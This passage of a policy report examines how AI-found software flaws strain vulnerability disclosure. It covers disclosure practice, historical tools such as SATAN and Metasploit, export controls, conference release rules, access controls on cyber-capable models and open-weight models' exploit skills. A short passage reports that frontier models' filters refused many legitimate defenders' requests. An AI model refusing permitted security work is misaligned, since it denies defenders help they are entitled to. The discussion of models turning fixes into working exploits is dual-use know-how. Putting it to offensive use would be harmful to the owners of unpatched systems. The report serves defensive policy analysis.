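1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it and for similar flaws nearby.
2. Organisations that protect many users, such as software distributors and web hosts, get early notice so that they can prepare.
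3. The responders bring in governments.
4. Once the fix and the publication date are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch comes out, the responders publish guidance and help people install it.

Maintainers decide which organisations to tell about a flaw first by considering how many people each one protects, how much time it needs and whether it can keep a secret. They give each organisation only the details it needs, and they reconsider the disclosure date if the flaw leaks, attackers start using it or a public code change reveals it.

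Every stage of disclosure adds people who might leak the flaw. OpenAI warns that even limited details can reveal a flaw, and it has asked maintainers and operators how to weigh early notice against the risk of a leak. For a flaw like PHP's, early notice seems worth the risk, because it lets a hosting company that can protect a million sites in one evening do so before attackers learn of the flaw. Without it, those sites would be open on the day of publication. In *PHP2Shell*, Katie Moussouris (2026) compares the case to the flaw that Dan Kaminsky found in the internet's address system, which many vendors also had to fix together. She expects many more such cases as people use AI to search the same basic software.

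That expectation is a problem for the plan. The PHP case took two months of work by several companies and at least one government. Nobody could repeat that effort for more than a small fraction of 100,000 flaws a year. A company that receives early notice of ten critical flaws at once also has a backlog to work through, just as the maintainers do.

Red Hat, which sells supported versions of Linux, also defends the traditional process. Emily Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argues that AI's speed can't replace a process that depends on people and trust. *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026), a Spanish article of the same title from MuyLinux, describes the main difficulty as getting clear information to maintainers, distributors and operators in time to protect users. The cohttp case suggests that attackers will not wait for that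 process to finish. Red Hat can answer that publishing sooner doesn't make a fix ready sooner. As a distributor, Red Hat benefits from early notice, but so do customers running older versions that it has to repair.

### Handling minor flaws in public

The curl project, by contrast, has asked finders since 26 October 2026 to post flaws of low or medium severity in its public issue tracker, and it keeps only the more serious ones secret. This rule would have made more than 90% of the submissions of recent years public. The maintainers hope that outsiders will help to assess reports and check fixes. They know outsiders are willing because every time curl announces a set of flaws, people immediately use AI to search the fixes for mistakes and omissions.

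Stenberg concedes that attackers will have slightly longer to use these flaws, since the details can be public for weeks before the release that fixes them. He accepts this because the flaws do limited harm and the team can't keep up otherwise. Finders might also mistake a serious flaw for a minor one and post it publicly, but in Stenberg's experience they almost never understate what they have found. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, thinks other projects should adopt a similar policy.

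A harder objection to answer is that attackers can combine minor flaws into a serious attack. CERT-EU considers the newest models particularly good at this. The low ratings of individual flaws are a poor guide to the harm they could do together. The policy still looks reasonable for curl, where most of the minor flaws are very unlikely to matter in practice. It would be riskier for a project that rates flaws less carefully or takes months to issue a release.

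Shorter deadlines for all flaws, such as the 30 or 45 days that Anthropic will apply from January 2027, are another response to rediscovery. The main argument against them is that they don't give maintainers any more time to clear the queue. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Madhavapeddy's answer that projects have to patch and release faster because attackers now need less time. For cohttp, six of the nine days from report to release came after the maintainers had proposed a fix, so a quicker release could have removed much of the danger. A faster release process would help much less where the fix itself takes weeks.

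### Sending maintainers finished work

The company that finds a flaw can also do more of the maintainers' work. On the oss-security list, Lucas Holt asked people who publish AI-found flaws to have their AI write a possible patch too, and Stanley agreed. According to SecurityWeek, researchers in OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme review findings, remove duplicates and develop patches before a maintainer sees anything, and more than 30 projects have joined. Anthropic sends many reports without such a review. The curl emails show the burden this puts on maintainers, though curl's maintainers had asked for the reports and Stenberg assumes that others would have found and reported the same flaws anyway.

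Human review before reporting doesn't guarantee useful results either. In June an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week on curl and produced 22 issues. By the time of *[Daniel's week] June 12, 2026*, Stenberg (2026), the maintainers had confirmed one as a vulnerability but hadn't finished checking the rest, so the final number may have been higher.

Patches from AI save some time, but a maintainer still has to understand them. For a few of the 45 OSS Scanner findings, the proposed patch was almost exactly right, but most of the fixes took human effort. For the one completely wrong finding, the suggested fix would have replaced correct code with code that contained the reported flaw, so a maintainer who accepted patches automatically would have made curl less secure. Machine-written patches can pass human review. Google DeepMind's CodeMender, an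 agent that finds and repairs flaws, had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects by the time CERT-EU wrote about it in 2026, though AI has reported far more flaws than that.

Installing patches automatically would address the last part of the queue. Browsers and phones already do this, and OpenAI has outlined a permanent scan of the whole internet that would either warn a site's owner or patch the site itself. The outages of November are a reason for caution, because a bad patch installed automatically could break thousands of systems at once. A gentler method, which CERT-EU recommends, is to block known attacks at the edge of a network while the patch is tested. Security providers can add such a filter within hours, and it is easier to remove than a patch. But the filter protects only systems whose traffic passes through it, and an attacker may find a request that it doesn't block.

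None of these methods easily reaches a copy of a library inside another product. Staff at a large US power company once asked the curl team to update a copy of libcurl that a security scanner had flagged on a Windows machine. Stenberg had to refuse because another program had installed the file, and only the people who had built that copy knew which settings they had used. A replacement with different settings would probably have crashed the program. Owners of cameras and routers have the same problem.

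OpenAI has raised the drastic possibility of using a vulnerability to get into a system and install the patch when its operators have lost administrative access. A failed attempt could disable the system. OpenAI raises the question only for governments and operators acting on systems they own or have permission to manage, so an old home camera would stay vulnerable unless its owner agreed.

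## Limits on publication, tools and model access

Disclosure rules apply once somebody has found a flaw. Researchers and AI companies can also try to make flaws harder for attackers to find by withholding a paper, its code, a trained model or a list of results, or by limiting who may use a commercial model. Defenders can use all of these too, so each restriction also hinders them.

### What researchers release

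Xu and colleagues released the code for Gemini. Marcelli and colleagues released their whole test framework, with its datasets and documentation, because outsiders often could not reproduce the field's published results. Chakraborty and colleagues, for example, had to rebuild Devign because they did not have its code. Yang and colleagues, by contrast, could rerun SBridge's evaluation and find its errors.

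Accurate error rates are probably more useful to defenders than to attackers, because defenders are harmed more when a tool wrongly reports that code is safe. Defenders without source code also have few alternatives to such tools.

The argument against releasing code is that it saves an intruder the work of building the system. Someone who can compile OpenSSL but knows nothing about neural networks could run a finished program. A capable group would save less work, because the papers describe the methods in detail and Marcelli and colleagues rebuilt several of them. Today's coding agents make rebuilding them easier still. Withholding the trained weights of a graph neural network like Gemini would achieve even less than withholding its code, because the network is quick to train. Withholding the weights of a frontier language model would achieve more, because very few organisations could afford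 to train one.

A list of confirmed vulnerable products is the most sensitive output. Researchers can publish totals and error rates, and send the product names only to the manufacturers. Other scientists lose little, because they can test the method on programs they compile themselves.

### SATAN and Metasploit

On 5 April 1995, Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released a free program called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. According to the CERT Coordination Center, it collected information about computers on a network by examining the services they ran, such as the file-sharing system NFS. Administrators could use it to find weak machines on their own networks, but anyone could also run it on someone else's. This Day in Tech History's *Could it be … SATAN?* describes a dispute over the ethics of giving the public such a powerful tool.

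Some of the people who handled break-ins were less worried. The Dutch response team, CERT-NL (1995), had tried SATAN before its release and was impressed. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, mocked the predicted wave of attacks and noted that the internet was still there. He doubted that many intruders would use so large a program, which had crashed a machine with 16 megabytes of memory. However, two days was too short a time to prove much, and Klaus had a rival scanner.

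Better evidence comes from *CERT Summary CS-95:01* (CERT Coordination Center, 1995), which described the attacks reported in the weeks before its release in late July. Most involved forged network addresses, programs that collected passwords, or NFS. Attacks and probes against NFS had increased greatly, and programs to automate them were widespread. SATAN may have helped intruders find weak NFS servers, but the summary doesn't mention it. Intruders evidently had tools of their own, including the password collectors, which often came as a kit.

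Longer records would help, but Howard (1998) notes in *Security Incidents on the Internet* that knowledge of real incidents was mostly anecdotal before his study. The 4,299 incidents he studied end in 1995, less than nine months after the SATAN scanner appeared. Intruders did use some public scanners. In the mid-1990s, several incidents involved sweeps of large address ranges with Klaus's Internet Security Scanner.

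Metasploit, which H. D. Moore first released in 2003, caused a sharper dispute because it contains working exploits. Defenders have used it to prove to sceptical managers that a flaw matters and to check that patches work, and intruders have used it to break in. Its net effect is hard to measure because contributors have good reason to write exploits for popular software and for flaws that are already under attack. Even if attackers use the flaws it covers more often than others, Metasploit may not be the cause.

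Neither dispute ended with the tool's withdrawal, and Metasploit became standard equipment for professional testers. The profession accepted the risk, but that doesn't show the risk was small. A similarity search is more like SATAN than Metasploit, because it identifies possible weaknesses without supplying an exploit. But SATAN had to contact the machines it examined, so an alert administrator could notice it. A search of downloaded firmware involves no contact with the victim's network, so an administrator there can't detect it.

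### When publication helps attackers more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research does more to help people misuse a technology or to help others prevent the misuse. They leave out the other benefits of open science, such as economic growth, so finding that publication helps misuse more wouldn't by itself justify secrecy.

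For an attacker, publication matters only if two conditions hold. The attacker must not have obtained the knowledge anyway, and must be able to use it. If $d$ is the chance that an attacker would have it without publication, and $a$ is the chance that an attacker who lacks it could put it to use, then publication raises the chance of misuse by

$$a\,(1-d).$$

Shevlane and Dafoe show the idea as a curve, without numbers. The figures here are invented.

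| Attacker | Would have it anyway | Could use a paper | Added by the paper | Could use finished software | Added by paper and software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0% | 5% | 5 points | 50% | 50 points |
| Criminal group with programmers | 20% | 60% | 48 points | 80% | 64 points |
| State agency | 90% | 95% | 9.5 points | 95% | 9.5 points |

The paper alone helps the criminal group most, since its members are skilled enough to apply the method but probably not to invent it. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". Finished software extends the zone to novices but makes no difference to the state agency. A team that publishes a paper and withholds the software would therefore mainly protect people from less skilled attackers.

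Researchers sometimes defend publication by arguing that another team will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every team in a field used it, nobody would hold anything back. They suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Defenders also benefit from published knowledge only if it is new to them and they can use it. There also has to be an effective remedy, someone to work on it, and a way to get it to the people at risk at a bearable cost. Shevlane and Dafoe think software flaws usually meet these conditions. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. Attackers are also fairly likely to find a software flaw without help.

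Their contrasting example is a 2003 paper about buildings where one master key opens every door. It showed how someone with an ordinary key could work out the master key. The only complete remedy was to give up the master-key system, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where people expected to publish such findings.

Shevlane and Dafoe worried that AI researchers were adopting the norms of computer security without checking whether they suited AI. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the release of its largest GPT-2 language models and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure". Critics also drew on computer security to argue for immediate release, for example that attackers could easily build their own model and that defenders needed to study the threat. But much misuse of AI exploits social behaviour rather than software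 flaws. Criminals had already faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone to get money from a company, and no software update can change the fact that people recognise each other by voice. Software might detect fake voices, but using it could mean monitoring calls, and forgers can train their systems to evade it. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

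That objection is weaker against a graph network for binaries because, although the network is AI research, the weaknesses it finds are in software, and many of them have patches. Delivering the patches is a bigger problem. A camera that its manufacturer no longer supports is more like a master-key lock, so the same tool could help defenders more with browsers and attackers more with old cameras. Shevlane and Dafoe also wrote before AI models began reporting flaws to maintainers faster than the maintainers could fix them, and "weeks" now looks optimistic for some projects.

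### The Wassenaar export controls

Governments have tried to restrict security tools through export law. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, countries agree to control exports of conventional weapons and of technology with military uses. In 2013 the members, then 41 countries, expanded the items they control to include equipment and software for creating, delivering or controlling "intrusion software", and technology for developing intrusion software. Each country applies the agreement through its own export rules, and the US Department of Commerce proposed rules for these additions in 2015.

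Security companies objected that the wording covered much of their ordinary work. According to Lawfare's *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, Symantec, FireEye and others said the definition of intrusion software included legitimate products that modify another program's code to protect a computer. The control on technology would also have covered proof-of-concept exploits, so an American researcher might have needed an export licence before sending a foreign router maker proof of a flaw. Academics pointed out that an exemption for published work would not protect the private discussions that come before publication. After receiving many such comments, the department withdrew the proposal.

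The members revised the agreement in 2017, exempting vulnerability disclosure and the response to security incidents. A participant in the negotiations wrote in The Hill that the aim was to avoid disrupting the internet's defences. Katie Moussouris told CyberScoop that researchers doing the exempted work would no longer have to worry about needing a licence to share their tools abroad.

The later US rule takes the same approach. Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, a law firm's summary, explains that the rule controls items specially designed to create, deliver or command intrusion software, but not the intrusion software itself. It also doesn't control technology for developing intrusion software when someone exports it for disclosure or incident response. The rule is complicated enough that the department's export bureau, BIS, published a long set of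 answers, *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* (2022).

A similarity search probably falls outside these export controls, since it neither creates nor delivers an attack. A system that builds exploits automatically comes much closer to being covered. The exemptions depend on the exporter's purpose, which makes sense because the same exploit can go to a vendor or to a criminal. But it also means the controls mainly affect companies and researchers who apply for licences, and have little effect on intruders who copy a program from the internet.

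### Conference rules

Academic conferences can influence what researchers release, because publishing there matters to their careers. USENIX Security, where Marcelli and colleagues published their comparison, is a leading conference. For 2026, it required every submission to include an ethics appendix, and researchers had to declare that they considered their plans for after publication ethical. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) explains the concern behind such rules, which is that a paper can help malicious people by revealing tools, methods or flaws.

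The same conference, USENIX Security, also required authors to share data and code. Under its *Ethics and open science policy*, it could reject even accepted papers whose authors did not comply.

The 2027 rules in USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026) relax the ethics requirement but keep most of the pressure on authors to share their research materials. The ethics appendix is now optional, though strongly encouraged, and reviewers may still reject a paper on ethical grounds. An open science appendix remains compulsory, and authors must publish whatever code, data and models they can. They may withhold material because of licences, harm to the people studied or "adversarial risk", but the organisers still want reviewers to see it in confidence if possible.

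Teams must therefore explain why they are withholding a search tool, but they need not discuss misuse when releasing one unless a reviewer asks. This default seems reasonable for a small graph network, because outsiders could rebuild it and its reported accuracy needs checking. It is less suitable for a program that writes exploits, where the outcome depends largely on whether reviewers accept the exception for adversarial risk.

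USENIX also lets authors ask for an embargo until the conference opens on 11 August 2027. Authors in the first round hand in their final papers on 14 January, so an embargo could give them almost seven more months to report flaws to manufacturers. But the conference can't prevent an earlier release, and its rules allow authors to post a paper online during review.

### Choosing who can use a model

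Unlike a researcher who publishes a paper, a company that runs a model on its own servers can choose its customers, refuse particular requests and close an account after misuse.

Anthropic gave access to Claude Mythos Preview to organisations it chose for Project Glasswing. The launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, Anthropic said it was adding about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so, each of which had to meet security requirements.

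OpenAI relies more on checking who its users are. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a shift away from restricting what models can do. Under OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, individuals verify their identity online and companies apply through a representative. OpenAI says its filters then block fewer of their requests for legitimate security work. It still forbids stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and testing systems without permission.

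The most permissive models are harder to get. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI first offered GPT-5.4-Cyber to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. In August OpenAI introduced a successor, GPT-5.6-Cyber, and divided its wider defence programme, Daybreak, into two tiers.

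Filters can be effective, as they were for GPT-5.5 in *ExploitGym*, but they also block defenders. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had faced high refusal rates across frontier models. Anyone refused can also switch to another model, as Madhavapeddy did, so refusals protect people only to the extent that the alternatives are worse.

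Identity checks reduce this burden by letting verified defenders past some of the filters. They also make it harder to pose as a security expert, as the group UNC2814 did with Gemini. But they can't establish what a person intends to do, and a criminal could steal a verified account. Anthropic's list is easier to supervise, but it leaves out more people who would use the model well.

Small maintainers are the most likely to be left out. Even 200 organisations are a tiny share of those that write software, and few volunteer projects or small camera makers could expect a place. Some benefit indirectly, because Glasswing partners also search open-source code and curl receives reports from Anthropic's scanner. But a maintainer who only receives reports cannot use the restricted model to test a proposed fix or dismiss a false alarm. OpenAI's programme is better in this respect because individuals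 can apply, although they may not get the most capable version. Wider access would still not solve the problem curl's maintainers describe, which is a lack of time more than of findings.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the lag of open models

None of these controls work once a company has published a model's weights, because people can run the model on their own or rented computers and the company can't take it back. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, therefore tried to limit what its open model learned. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training. The company then compared several models on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

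| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, but removed only about a sixth of its improvement over Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* suggests a reason. K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training across hundreds of kinds of task, so it presumably kept K3's knowledge of security. Writing an exploit also draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to improve. On a test of coding agents, K3.1 Pro came within a point of Claude Opus 5.5.

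Moonshot's restraint therefore seems to have done Moonshot little harm, but it achieved little because anyone who wanted a stronger open model for this kind of task could choose DeepSeek's. Defenders who need to know whether a flaw is exploitable also get a slightly worse answer from K3.1 Pro than they would from the version Moonshot kept back.

According to NIST, Kimi K3 scored 32% on *ExploitBench*, better than any open model available in June. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models. TechInformed reports that the government agencies that tested it thought it could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, if someone directed it and gave it initial access. K3.1 Pro is probably more capable, since it solved more than twice as many tasks on Moonshot's test.

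How long a restriction remains useful depends on how quickly open models catch up to closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since closed models first reached the scores that open models have now. The research group Epoch AI measures the lag on a general index of ability, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by its researcher Barry, measures it on an index of security tasks.

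| Measure | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| Raschka, 3 December 2026 | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Epoch AI, general ability | Best available, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Barry, security tasks | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The relevant lag is the longer one, on security tasks, and it is still little more than half a year. Open models can also now do real damage. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3 turned fixes for Firefox into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

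Even when the weights are public, a model such as K3.1 Pro is too large for an ordinary laptop. It has nearly three trillion parameters, so at one byte each it would need about three terabytes of memory. A criminal group can rent the hardware, but that costs money and leaves records. The graph network Gemini and others like it are so small that hardware is hardly an obstacle.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open models lag by six or seven months, an equivalent would appear in October or November. By 2 November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, so most of the expected head start had passed before most of those flaws were fixed. Anthropic's count excludes fixes that Glasswing partners made in their own private code, so the head start may have helped large companies more than open-source projects.
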